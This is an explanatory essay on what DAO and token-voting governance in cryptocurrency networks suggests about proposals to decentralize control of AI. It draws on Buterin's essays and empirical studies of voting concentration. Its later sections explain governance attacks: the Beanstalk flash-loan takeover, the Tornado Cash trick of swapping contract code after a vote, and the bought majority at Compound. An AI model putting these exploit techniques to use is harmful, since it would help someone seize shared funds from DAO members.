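# What the governance of cryptocurrency networks shows about proposals to decentralize control of AI

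## What is proposed for AI, and how blockchain governance works

Proposals to decentralize the governance of AI would move decisions about advanced AI systems from a few companies to larger groups: people who hold a digital token, operators of a network, contributors to a model, or the public. Advocates say this would make AI more accountable, safer, or both. Many of these advocates come from cryptocurrency, where since 2016 networks of strangers have voted on how to spend shared funds, rewritten shared software and decided what to do about thefts. Real money depended on those decisions, and much of the record is public.

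A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which update it by common rules so that no single operator can alter it. Bitcoin, the oldest, records payments. Ethereum, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin co-founded, also stores smart contracts, programs that run as written when someone calls them. A smart contract can hold money and release it only after a vote. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that controls its funds or software through member votes and rules written into smart contracts.

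### Three different proposals

"Decentralized AI" can mean that token holders govern an AI network, that contributors or the public govern a particular model, or, in its loosest sense, only that many independent developers exist and nobody governs the whole. An argument for one of these arrangements may not support the others.

The case for giving token holders control rests mainly on enforcement. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, recall that 4,000 Google employees petitioned in 2018 against the use of their technology in autonomous warfare, and that management gave up a military contract. The employees had no vote, so management could later reverse its decision. In a DAO, the members' decision would be binding. They could decide which AI projects to fund, set the terms of service and choose who may use the result, and the blockchain would keep a record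 of retraining, code changes and accidents that nobody could secretly edit. In his 2021 essay *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, Buterin adds a financial reason, which is that a project that starts as a DAO can pay its developers properly without a founder deciding in advance who receives the money.

Clifton and colleagues worked at Algovera, which funds AI projects in this way and also paid for their paper. Their other example is SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded. They report that both organizations fund work on subjects such as climate change, food security and precision medicine. Bittensor is a similar network that pays for machine-learning work in its own token. The grants they list are some evidence that token holders can fund good work, but no evidence that they would vote to restrain work that is profitable and dangerous, which is the harder part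 of the claim.

Government by contributors or the public allocates influence per person, or by work done, instead of by money. Clifton and colleagues point to EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained and released a large language model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and publicly debated the ethics and safety of doing so. It used no blockchain. Clifton and colleagues would also give ownership stakes to users and to the annotators who label training data. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) praises pol.is, software that finds points of agreement between otherwise hostile groups, and suggests that similar methods could democratize the institutions that work on AI. This form of government is attractive because a person harmed by a model has a say without buying anything. But somebody must first decide who counts as a person or a contributor, and few members of the public know enough about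 AI to judge a technical question. The EleutherAI example also doesn't show whether public debate changed any decision.

The best-known statement of the idea of many developers with no common government is in the same essay by Buterin, where he calls it "polytheistic AI". The theory is that if many companies and people build AI systems of roughly equal strength, none can dominate the rest. Buterin wrote days after OpenAI's board had tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he complained of plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He also ran nine small polls on social media that asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by one body with a ten-year lead. Delay won in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and by at least two to one in seven. The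 respondents were people who happened to follow a cryptocurrency founder, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

Buterin does not think that polytheism is enough. Ethereum's developers have tried for years to stop any one version of its software from dominating. The share of the leading version, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but the market did not achieve this without deliberate effort. Buterin expects dominance to be harder to prevent in AI, because a system that improves itself could pull ahead quickly, and no outside force could then restore the balance.

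His own programme is d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It asks developers to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves (secure software, clean indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make) without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free institutions survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that people end up at war or under a permanent protector where attack is easy. In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), he criticizes his allies who favour decentralized AI for neglecting defence. Spreading a dangerous capability widely may prevent one faction's dictatorship, he argues, but still leave a constant risk of catastrophe.

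Buterin made related arguments in December 2026 against a scheme that he and the blogger Scott Alexander call Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He replied that a closed race would concentrate decisions and create mistrust among the laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Although he is the most prominent advocate of decentralization, his remedies include international oversight as well as access to open models, distributed defences and cryptographic checks, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

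### How a proposal becomes a change

A governance token resembles a share in a company because it carries both a vote and a stake in the enterprise, according to The Defiant. Most DAOs use a standard type of Ethereum token and give each token one vote, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025). Under this system, called token-weighted voting, somebody with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes and can get more by buying or borrowing tokens.

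Votes can be held off-chain or on-chain. An off-chain vote takes place on an ordinary website such as Snapshot and costs voters little, but the result takes effect only if the people who control the software choose to carry it out. In an on-chain vote, voters pay transaction fees, and a smart contract counts the tokens and can carry out the outcome automatically. Many groups hold an off-chain vote as a straw poll before an on-chain one.

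An invented network called Alder, which runs a language model, illustrates the steps. Alder has issued 100 million tokens, worth $2 each. Its smart contracts hold a treasury and a registry entry naming the model version operators should run on their machines. Ines, a developer, wants Alder to pay her team 500,000 tokens for a new version that answers more questions about chemistry.

Alder's rules require the support of one million tokens to submit a proposal. Ines has 20,000, so she publishes her plan on a forum, wins an off-chain poll and persuades Omar, a delegate who votes on behalf of other token holders, to submit it. About 1,400 holders have assigned him a total of three million votes, but they keep their tokens and can take the votes back. Omar submits code that pays a set amount to a specified address and replaces one registry entry with another. He attaches an explanation in English,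 but only the code takes effect, even if the two differ.

Two days later the contract records how many votes each account has. Tokens bought later do not count on this proposal. Voting stays open for five days and ends with nine million votes in favour and five million against, while the holders of the other 86 million tokens do not vote. Alder's quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid result, is four million, so the proposal passes with 64% of the votes cast, which represent 9% of all tokens. Opponents could have reversed the result by buying slightly more than four million tokens before the contract recorded the balances, which would have cost a little over $8 million at the market price. With enough collateral, they could have borrowed instead and paid only the interest on a short loan.

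The code then enters a timelock, a compulsory delay that lasts two days in Alder's case. During the delay, programmers can read the code again, and holders who dislike the decision can sell. Afterward, anyone can send the transaction that triggers execution. The contract then pays Ines's team and rewrites the registry entry without a manager's signature. This changes only a ledger, so operators still have to load the new model onto their own computers. The procedure also includes no test of whether the model's chemistry answers are dangerous.

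### Power outside the vote

Validators check and order a blockchain's transactions. Their influence is usually proportional to the tokens they have staked, meaning deposited as security. If Alder runs on its own blockchain, its validators can leave out the transaction that executes Ines's proposal. One validator acting alone can only delay it, because the next may include it. A large enough group can block it permanently, or install altered software that freezes an account or reverses a payment, all without a vote by token holders.

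Many networks also give special powers to a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of key holders sign. Suppose Alder has a security council, a small group with authority to act in emergencies, and any nine of its twelve members can cancel a proposal during the timelock. Nine members could then overrule nine million votes, and any four could prevent the council from cancelling a harmful proposal by refusing to sign.

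At Alder, a proposal passes if nobody signs. In *d/acc*, Buterin sketches an emergency brake for AI with the opposite default. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorization every week. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so one body's refusal would halt them all. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, but he would use it only if legal liability for users, deployers and developers proved too weak. The proposal uses a cryptocurrency technique but gives control to three institutions rather than a crowd.

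The last resort for dissenters is a fork, in which they copy the software and the ledger, adopt different rules and carry on separately. A contested fork can leave two rival networks. How much dissenters can take with them varies. Buterin (2021), in *Governance Beyond Token Voting*, a reprint of his coin-voting essay under another title, compares Tezos, a separate blockchain, with MakerDAO, a lending application built on Ethereum. If an attacker captured the governance of Tezos, its community could fork and lose nothing except the considerable effort of coordinating. MakerDAO's users could copy the program too, but the attacker would keep the ether they had deposited as collateral. Alder's dissenters could copy the registry, but they could run the model only if Alder had released open weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and if they could pay for the hardware.

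### Buterin's objection to token rule

The same essay attacks token-weighted voting. In a post that ForkLog reproduced, Buterin summarized the argument that decentralized governance is necessary, but that coin voting in its current form has "many acknowledged and unacknowledged dangers".

Some of those dangers arise even when no one acts maliciously. A small holder's vote almost never changes a result, so small holders have little reason to study proposals, and large holders prevail. People who use or depend on a network without owning its token have no vote. Delegation may help with apathy, but it does not fix what Buterin considers the deeper fault. Token voting assumes that voters will protect the value of what they own, but financial arrangements can separate the vote from the financial stake. Someone who borrows tokens can vote to wreck the project and then return them, and the lender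 bears the loss in value.

Buterin gave three reasons why so few attackers had tried this by 2021: communities were close-knit, markets for borrowing votes were immature, and a few wealthy holders owned enough tokens to make bribery difficult. The last reason implies that spreading tokens more evenly to make voting more democratic would also remove a protection against bribery.

DL News reports that he still wants more DAOs, and better ones. His suggestions in the 2021 essay include letting votes decide fewer things, delaying their effect by up to 90 days, and giving votes to verified individuals or to people who have done useful work. He concedes that judging who has done useful work itself requires good governance, and would begin with 10 to 100 chosen early contributors. The failures of token-weighted voting are therefore strong evidence against token-governed AI networks, but much weaker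 evidence against public governance of a model.

### Four tests, and two separate claims

Four tests can be used to compare a token vote with a company board. Dispersed control means that no single person or firm can decide alone. Counting accounts cannot establish this, because one person can hold many. If a single fund owned eight million of the nine million votes for Ines's proposal, Alder would fail this test. Answerability means that the people affected by decisions can identify, question, sanction and replace those who make them. Omar passes in part, since his supporters can withdraw their votes. An anonymous holder with five million tokens fails, and a bystander harmed by the chemistry answers can replace neither Omar nor the holder.

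Power to stop means someone can halt a harmful action before it does damage. At Alder, this depends on a two-day period and nine signatures. Exit means dissenters can leave with a working version of the system.

Answerability is the main test of whether governance is "more accountable", because accountability is a relation between the people who decide and the people who bear the consequences. "Safer" refers to how much harm occurs, which depends most directly on power to stop. An arrangement can do better on one measure and worse on the other. *My techno-optimism* describes OpenAI's board in November 2023 as five unaccountable people acting on secret information. If they had been right that the company was a danger, a board of that kind might still have been the quickest way to stop it, although this board's attempt failed after employees threatened to leave en masse. Balietti and colleagues,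 who are sympathetic to DAOs, accept that quick decisions from the top often work better in a crisis.

Even a well-run vote can add to the danger. Clifton and colleagues imagine a DAO that discovers a plausible route to artificial general intelligence. It would have to tell its members what it had found before they could vote on whether to proceed, and any of them could leak it. They also concede that a DAO run entirely by an AI system would be hard to shut down, though they doubt that anyone could shut down such a system on a company's servers either.

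The ability to leave and the power to shut a model down conflict most sharply over open weights. The files that let Alder's dissenters leave with a working model also let anyone keep running it after Alder has voted to withdraw it. Buterin would reply that the danger often starts at the centre, and that the ability to leave is also a safety measure if the people who can shut the model down are themselves the threat.

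## Who votes when tokens are votes

Dispersed control is the easiest of the four tests to measure. A blockchain publicly records how many tokens each account holds and, where voting takes place on-chain, every ballot. Since 2022, several research groups have used these records to work out how many accounts decide votes in the larger DAOs. They have mostly studied the same few organizations: Compound, Aave and MakerDAO, which run lending applications; Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts; and ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, which gives accounts readable names. In most of the DAOs they measured, about ten accounts or fewer control a majority of the votes in use. The implications are less clear, because the largest voters rarely overrule the rest.

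### Two measures of concentration

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across a whole population. It is the average difference between the holdings of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one of many holders has everything. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half the votes, which is enough to win every decision that needs a simple majority if they agree.

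Suppose ten people hold 100 tokens between them: 18, 15, 13, 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3. The three largest holders have 46 votes and the four largest have 58, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 4. The Gini coefficient is about 0.25. The people with 10, 9, 8 and 7 tokens have no time to study proposals, so they all delegate their votes to the smallest holder, a developer they trust. The developer now has 37 votes, 34 of which come from other people's tokens. The developer and the holder of 18 together have 55 votes, so the Nakamoto coefficient falls to 2. If the holders of 15, 13 and 12 then lose interest and stop voting, only 60 votes are left, and the developer alone has a majority. Nobody has bought a vote or broken a rule, and the four who delegated can still take their votes back.

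Both measures can mislead. Thousands of accounts with a few cents' worth of tokens push the Gini coefficient towards 1, however the large holdings are distributed. Even in the example, the Gini coefficient after the delegation is 0.30 among the six people who still have votes and 0.58 among all ten. The Nakamoto coefficient is more useful here because it ignores small accounts, but it counts accounts and not people, so the true number of people may be lower.

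### From holders to voters

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) uses data on the holders and delegates of Compound, Uniswap and ENS up to 1 March 2022, and votes on 84 Compound proposals and 10 Uniswap proposals. Compound had about 188,000 holders, Uniswap 307,000 and ENS 58,000. The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together had a majority of the votes, was 8 for Compound, 11 for Uniswap and 18 for ENS. The Gini coefficients among delegates ranged from 0.91 for ENS to above 0.99 for Uniswap. On an average proposal at Compound or Uniswap, people voted with fewer than 10% of all tokens, or 15% of those in circulation, so somebody with 7.5% of the circulating tokens could have won.

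Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, extended the count to 21 DAOs as of 31 January 2023. They left out exchanges and smart contracts, whose tokens usually cannot vote. Fewer than ten delegates together held a majority of the voting power in 17 of the 21 DAOs, and three or fewer did in 12 of them. Their figures for six DAOs show how the number of people needed for a majority changes between owning tokens and voting with them.

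| DAO | What it runs | Holders needed for a majority | Delegates needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Account names | 94 | 19 |
| Gitcoin | Grants for shared software | 42 | 10 |
| Uniswap | Exchange | 30 | 11 |
| Compound | Lending | 25 | 6 |
| Braintrust | Freelance work | 11 | 1 |
| Fei | Dollar-pegged currency | 7 | 12 |

The number was lower among delegates than among holders in 16 of the 21. At Compound, most of the drop probably came from inactive tokens rather than from delegates pooling votes. A Compound holder must assign the votes to an account, which can be their own, before the tokens count. Delegates who mainly represented one holder had about 90% of Compound's votes, so there was little pooling. Most of the other holders had never activated their tokens.

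Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, examined 9,500 ballots cast on 133 Compound proposals between March 2020 and November 2022. Half the proposals drew 38 voters or fewer. Counting from the largest voter down, it took an average of 2.84 voters to reach half the votes on a proposal, and never more than five. For the typical proposal that took effect, two voters could have met the quorum and carried the vote by themselves. Three investment firms, Polychain Capital, Bain Capital Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz (known as a16z), held a third of all the votes available. Nearly one ballot in five carried no votes. Feichtinger and colleagues, who saw the same thing at ENS, suspect that many users do not know they must delegate their voting power to themselves before they vote. The median cost of casting a Compound ballot was $1.48 and the highest was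 $294, which is trivial for an investment firm but can exceed the value of a small holding.

Measured turnout depends heavily on the denominator. Messias and colleagues divided by activated tokens only and put Compound's average turnout at 33%, more than three times the figure from Fritsch and colleagues. About 27% of Compound's tokens were active in November 2022, so 33% of active tokens is about 9% of all tokens, which agrees with the lower figure.

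The gap is even wider at Cardano, a blockchain where holders assign votes to representatives. According to DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics*, the median turnout in the twelve decisions up to November 2026 was 70.4% of the representatives' voting power, about the same as at a company meeting. But those representatives represent only 14.7% of the coins in circulation, so roughly a tenth of the coins took part. Holders had set nearly twice as many coins to abstain permanently. Six representatives cast half of the votes in a typical decision.

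These problems were still present in 2025. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the smart contracts of 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using balances from 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, ten accounts had more than half the voting power. In 36 of the 48, an account must register before it can vote, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the tokens outside treasuries and unvested allocations.

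Many of these tokens go unvoted for reasons other than apathy. Exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase held over 10% of them on average, mostly for customers who have no way to vote from an exchange account, and many lending contracts have no voting function. When Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, users protested until it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. Lido, which stakes ether for its users, doesn't require registration, and Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote there, so its customers depend on it choosing not to vote with their tokens.

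Ownership figures alone may not show who votes, though. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, found that 100 accounts held over 80% of the tokens in each of four projects (Aave, MakerDAO, Uniswap and the smaller Ampleforth), both in late 2022 and in May 2023. Accounts linked to Uniswap itself held 43% of its tokens. Some of these may belong to its treasury, which should not vote, and some to its founders, who can. Born and colleagues could not separate the two using public data.

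### What the largest voters do with their power

Fritsch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power. A delegate has potential power over a proposal if switching sides would have changed the result, and exercised power if not voting would have changed it. At Compound, four of the largest delegates had most of the potential power, and one of them could have reversed five of the nine votes it took part in. Exercised power was far rarer. The largest delegates, who together held 90% of the votes, disagreed as a group with all the others on 6 of the 84 Compound proposals and 1 of the 10 at Uniswap.

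This is good evidence that a few large holders were not routinely forcing decisions on everyone else. It doesn't show that small holders had much influence. People who expect to lose may not bother to vote, and a proposal that the large holders dislike may never reach a ballot. Half of Compound's proposals got at least 99.99% of the votes cast, which suggests most disagreements were settled before voting began. All 133 proposals came from only 33 accounts.

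A proposal's author seems to matter a great deal to how the vote turns out. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analyses 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, the off-chain voting site, from October 2020 to November 2023. Options the proposal's author voted for got a vote share 58.8 percentage points higher than similar options the author did not choose. For proposals where the researchers could subtract the author's own tokens, the advantage was 45.6 points with those tokens and 29.7 without them, so about two thirds of it came from other voters. In the largest financial DAOs the advantage was smaller, between 27 and 33 points.

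These correlations could arise because voters follow an author whose name and ballot they can see on the screen, or because authors put forward only what they already know to be popular. Company managers set the agenda at shareholder meetings and seldom lose a vote. DAOs have no such managers, but whoever drafts a proposal seems to have some of the same advantage.

Small groups of active voters can also decide quickly and well. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and MakerDAO had about $3.1 billion of USDC among its own reserves. Born and colleagues recount that MakerDAO's risk team drafted emergency limits on its exposure, and token holders approved them and put them into effect within 48 hours. Compound's record is more mixed. Its voters passed proposal 62, which had a bug that let users claim about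 $50 million more in tokens than they were owed. Afterwards they chose a security firm, OpenZeppelin, from three competing bids to check future proposals. In both cases token holders did best when they had specialists to rely on.

### Solana's vote of August 2026

When a result is close, small details of the voting system can decide it. Solana is a blockchain whose validators vote with the tokens that other people have staked with them. In August 2026 they voted on SGP-0002, a proposal to double the rate at which the creation of new tokens falls each year, from 15% to 30%. The proposal needed 66.67% of the votes for and against, and it got 67.00%, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix*.

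The proposal may have passed only because of a software repair. Under Solana's new rules, someone who has staked tokens with a validator can vote separately from it. In the earlier software, if the staker voted first, the ballot was counted only once the validator had voted, and it could be left out if the validator never did. In August, 212 stakers with 2.81 million SOL, Solana's token, were with validators that did not vote. Asymmetric Research, an outside security firm, estimated that under the old software support would have been 66.65%, and the proposal would have failed by two hundredths of a percentage point. The repair went live on 3 August, three weeks before voting opened, because the firm had read the code and reported the flaw on 10 July.

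One exchange had a much larger effect. Six hours before the close, support stood at 65.4%, according to The Defiant's *Solana Validators Approve Doubling Disinflation in First Governance Vote With Kraken Reversing*. The larger of two validators run by the exchange Kraken then moved about 8.1 million SOL from against to for. An earlier count in Helius' *Solana Governance* implies that people had staked about 410 million SOL in total. Even if all of it had voted, Kraken's switch would have been worth two percentage points, six times the winning margin. (The Defiant calculated that the proposal would have passed anyway, which does not fit a final result of 67.00%.)

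The stake behind Kraken's validators included customers' tokens. Solana Compass' *Kraken Votes No on Both Supply Proposals, Pushing SGP-0002 Below the Threshold* points out that those customers could override the exchange if they noticed before voting closed. Some stakers elsewhere did override their validators. Solana Compass' *SGP-0002 Passes* cites an analyst who thinks the proposal would have failed if holders of JitoSOL, a tradable token that represents staked SOL, had not done so in the closing hours. The margin was so small that several groups can each correctly claim to have decided the result. The vote only approved a direction, and a separate technical proposal has to pass before the schedule changes.

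Solana also shows why high turnout can be hard to interpret. CryptoSlate's *Solana governance sets new participation record outpacing past US presidential elections* celebrated the turnout in an earlier vote on inflation, SIMD-228, which failed with 61.39% support. But Solana measures turnout as a share of staked tokens, not of people as in an election. Low turnout can be hard to interpret too, because people may stay away to keep a vote below its quorum. Helius saw signs that some did so in the SIMD-228 vote.

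### The comparison with shareholders

Defenders of token voting can answer that companies have the same faults. Anyone can buy shares and the votes that come with them, and many shareholders abstain.

Shareholders abstain much less than token holders. Fritsch and colleagues cite a turnout of about 70% among shareholders of US companies. In their review of DAOs, Balietti and colleagues report an average turnout of 6.3% in DAOs, against 70–80% in companies. More also depends on each vote in a DAO. Shareholders mostly elect directors, who run the company and have a legal (fiduciary) duty to act in its interest, while token holders settle the details themselves. Born and colleagues sorted 248 proposals by subject and found that 28% concerned risk settings, such as how much a user may borrow against a given asset, and 23% concerned which assets to accept. Compound's voters faced a new proposal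 about once a week.

*Decentralized Governance and the Lessons of Corporate Governance*, by the corporate lawyers Schwartz, Adlerstein and colleagues, points out that the token holders who decide these questions owe nobody a fiduciary duty. Messias and colleagues give an example. Alameda Research, the trading firm affiliated with the exchange FTX, proposed that Compound let its users borrow against WBTC, a token backed by bitcoin. Alameda was one of the biggest issuers of WBTC, and the change went through after three attempts. The change may have been sensible, but a company director with such an interest would normally have to declare it.

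Delegation is a better defence, at least where people use it as intended. ENS gave tokens to its users and required them to name a delegate when claiming. As a result, about 60% of its holders had a say in an average vote, directly or through a delegate, and delegates who did not depend on any single large holder had about half of the votes. At Compound and Uniswap, such delegates had around a tenth of the votes or less.

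Holders may not choose their delegates well. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), popular websites such as Tally let users sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters, or at random, but offer little help in finding one who shares their views. Sorting by voting power is likely to send more votes to the delegates who already have the most. Pahari and colleagues found that Gitcoin's ten largest delegates had a share of the votes 19.5 percentage points greater than that of its ten largest direct voters.

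The public voting record is a clear advantage over companies. A listed company usually publishes only totals, while anyone can look up how each account voted at Compound, with how many tokens and at what minute. Researchers used this record to trace Alameda's proposals and recalculate every result. But the record doesn't name the accounts' owners, which makes them hard to question or penalize. Messias and colleagues could identify the owners of 114 of 3,335 voting accounts, including about half of the most influential ones. Born and colleagues searched forums, social media and transaction trails for the 68 top voters in their four projects, and could not identify 36.8% of them. In their second period, the unidentified share was 46%.

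Two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied check identities. Goldfinch, a lending project, lets anyone hold its token and checks only those who want to vote, and holders have registered 0.43% of the tokens. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against losses, checks everyone before they can own a token, and 72% are eligible to vote. A DAO can therefore check its voters' identities without losing most of them, although checking every member gives up the openness that attracts many people to DAOs.

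A holder who dislikes a decision can still sell, usually within minutes. If many do, the price falls and the large holders who made the decision lose the most, which gives them a reason to be careful. Selling is a weaker protection than forking, because the seller gives up the system in exchange for money. The seller's vote also passes to the buyer, who may be the person the seller was worried about.

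Control can also become concentrated because holders want to stay free to sell their tokens. The exchanges Curve and Balancer share their profits with people who lock up their tokens, for up to four years at Curve. Locking has a benefit, since Pahari and colleagues found no case in which an attacker had taken over a DAO with such a rule by buying votes. But many holders want the income without the wait, so they give their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes and gives back a substitute that they can trade. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53% of the votes at Curve, and another, Aura, has 65% at Balancer.

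The right to sell helps people who never held a token only indirectly, when a decision that harms them also lowers the price, as a theft from depositors would. If a decision harms outsiders but raises profits, the price rises. Someone who has lent money through Compound without owning its token can at least withdraw the money, but a person hurt by what a stranger did with an AI model has no deposit to withdraw or token to sell.

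Shareholders' right to sell doesn't protect a factory's neighbours either. The neighbours rely on courts and regulators, who can find the company and its directors. Born and colleagues conclude that public data on DAOs do not yet show whom a regulator could hold responsible. Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah have begun to address this by letting DAOs register as legal entities, which an injured person can sue. The Wyoming law also protects individual token holders from liability for the organization's debts.

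## Beanstalk, Tornado Cash and Compound: control taken through the vote

Someone can also gain a majority for a single vote. At Beanstalk in 2022, an attacker won a majority with a loan that lasted one transaction. At Tornado Cash in 2023, an attacker replaced a proposal's code after voters had approved it. At Compound in 2024, a group bought and borrowed enough tokens to win narrowly, and people still disagree about whether that was an attack.

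### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

Beanstalk issued Beans, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and gave votes to people who deposited assets with it. Under its emergency rule, according to the security firm Halborn, a proposal with two thirds of the votes could take effect after 24 hours instead of going through the usual process.

The attacker got the votes with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the software undoes the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes the sequence. The attacker deposited enough Beans to be allowed to make a proposal, then submitted code that would transfer Beanstalk's assets, and waited a day. On 17 April 2022 the attacker borrowed about $1 billion and deposited it, which gave them a two-thirds majority.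 In the same transaction, they invoked the emergency rule, emptied Beanstalk and repaid the loan.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 attacks on DAOs, puts the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. In *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers, Beanstalk Farms, count $77 million in stolen assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens. Those tokens probably account for much of the difference between the damage and the profit.

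The 24-hour wait came before the votes, when it should have come after them. Anyone could read the malicious code for a day, but nothing suggested that it would pass, and once it had the votes, nobody had time to react. The Paypers reported that the project's leaders admitted their method of counting votes did not resist flash loans. Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* records that the developers disputed this.

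After the theft, the developers switched off governance, paused the whole system and destroyed the Beans left in the attacker's contract. They then began looking for new capital to restart Beanstalk. A small team therefore already had the power to stop the system, but the attack was over before they could use it.

### Tornado Cash: the code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash, which the US Treasury had sanctioned, mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace payments. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on upgrades. On 20 May 2023 they approved one that was supposedly the same as an earlier upgrade, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. The new upgrade's stated purpose was to penalize cheating by relayers, the operators who forward users' withdrawals.

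The proposal contained one extra function that let its author erase the contract. Normally nobody can change the code at an Ethereum address. But a new contract's address can depend only on which account creates it and how many contracts that account has created before. The attacker had published the proposal through an intermediate contract that could also be erased and then recreated at the same address, with its count reset to zero. After the vote, the attacker erased both contracts, recreated the intermediary, and used it to put different code at the address that the voters had approved. 0xvj (2023), a programmer's account of the attack, explains the technique in detail.

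The newsletter writer Molly White reported that the new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, a majority. The attacker then withdrew TORN that other people had locked up in order to vote, and sold much of it. Estimates of the proceeds range from about $750,000 to $1.1 million.

Voters could have discovered the extra function by comparing the new proposal with the old one line by line. OpenZeppelin (2023), the security firm that also checks Compound's proposals, advises being especially suspicious when a self-destruct command appears together with a contract that deploys other contracts. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* says there was another hint the week before, when someone opened many accounts with no tokens in the voting system and people dismissed this as a failed attack. But no voter could have read the replacement code, because it did not yet exist at that address. A governance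 contract can guard against this by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved code and running only code that matches it.

A day after taking control, the attacker proposed to give it back by reducing their own votes to zero. The proposal passed by a large majority on 26 May. Voters had to trust code from the person who had just deceived them, and the attacker had enough votes to block the proposal. Nobody has established the motive. OpenZeppelin guesses that the attacker cared more about selling the TORN than about holding the system hostage. TORN's price movements fit this guess. According to Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*, TORN fell by more than 36% after the attack and recovered by over 8% after the offer. The recovery would have helped anyone with TORN left to sell.

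### Compound: a purchase, a narrow win and a settlement

Under Proposal 289, Compound would invest 499,000 of its COMP tokens, then worth about $24 million, in a vault called goldCOMP. The Golden Boys, a group led by a large holder known as Humpy, had created the vault. Voting ended on 28 July 2024 with 682,191 votes in favour and 633,636 against, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Only 57 accounts voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

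Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, traced the group's tokens to 29 accounts. These accounts had received about 564,000 COMP through four exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound. Critics had estimated the group's holding at 325,000 COMP. In the third vote the group attempted, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes.

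The group appears to have hidden its strength on purpose. Its second attempt drew about 118,500 votes for and 578,660 against, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). In the third vote, it again had only about 118,600 votes until the final half hour. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that the second attempt was bait to measure how many votes the opposition could raise.

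Pahari and colleagues partly blame voter apathy, and write that opposition fell with each attempt. By the vote tallies, however, it rose by about 55,000 votes between the last two attempts. Opposition was also unusually high, exceeding Compound's average total turnout of 508,000 votes in the first half of 2024. The opponents lost because the other side had votes they had not known about.

Humpy rejected the accusation of stealing because the money would go into a "Trust Setup" that allowed only certain actions. One signer of the group's multisig did not know about the vote but considered the others "self-serving but good actors". The group also had about $27 million of its own money in COMP, so it would lose money if it ruined Compound. The token fell by nearly 7% after the vote. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro similarly defended a later takeover, at BonkDAO in 2026. According to *Exploit or Just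 Lax Governance?*, he considered votes bought on the open market more defensible than much of the voting power allocated to insiders.

The main objection was to the terms of the investment. The delegate Wintermute pointed out that Compound could vote to permit a withdrawal, but only the Golden Boys could carry it out. They could also choose who voted with the deposited tokens. alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimated that this would have raised the group's share of all COMP from 6% to 11%, or 1.1 million votes. No Compound proposal had received one million votes in favour since December 2022. The vote was valid under Compound's rules, and Humpy may have meant to pay the promised returns. But the winners had voted themselves control of common property that the losers could not recover, and probably control of later votes too, which a company director would have to answer for in court.

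Compound's two-day timelock gave the opponents time to respond. An hour after the result, a member called Arr00 submitted a proposal to transfer control of the timelock to a community group. Compound would record the balances for that vote about three hours before the grant could take effect, so the granted tokens would not count. Meanwhile, Bryan Colligan, who ran Compound's growth programme, offered Humpy a settlement. According to The Defiant, Compound would create a staking product that paid 30% of its current and future reserves to people who staked COMP if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 by the end of 29 July. Humpy agreed. Humpy's bloc, which had bought its votes, thus won the promise of an income for every staker, including itself. The negotiation took less than two days, and most holders had no part in it.

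### When capture pays

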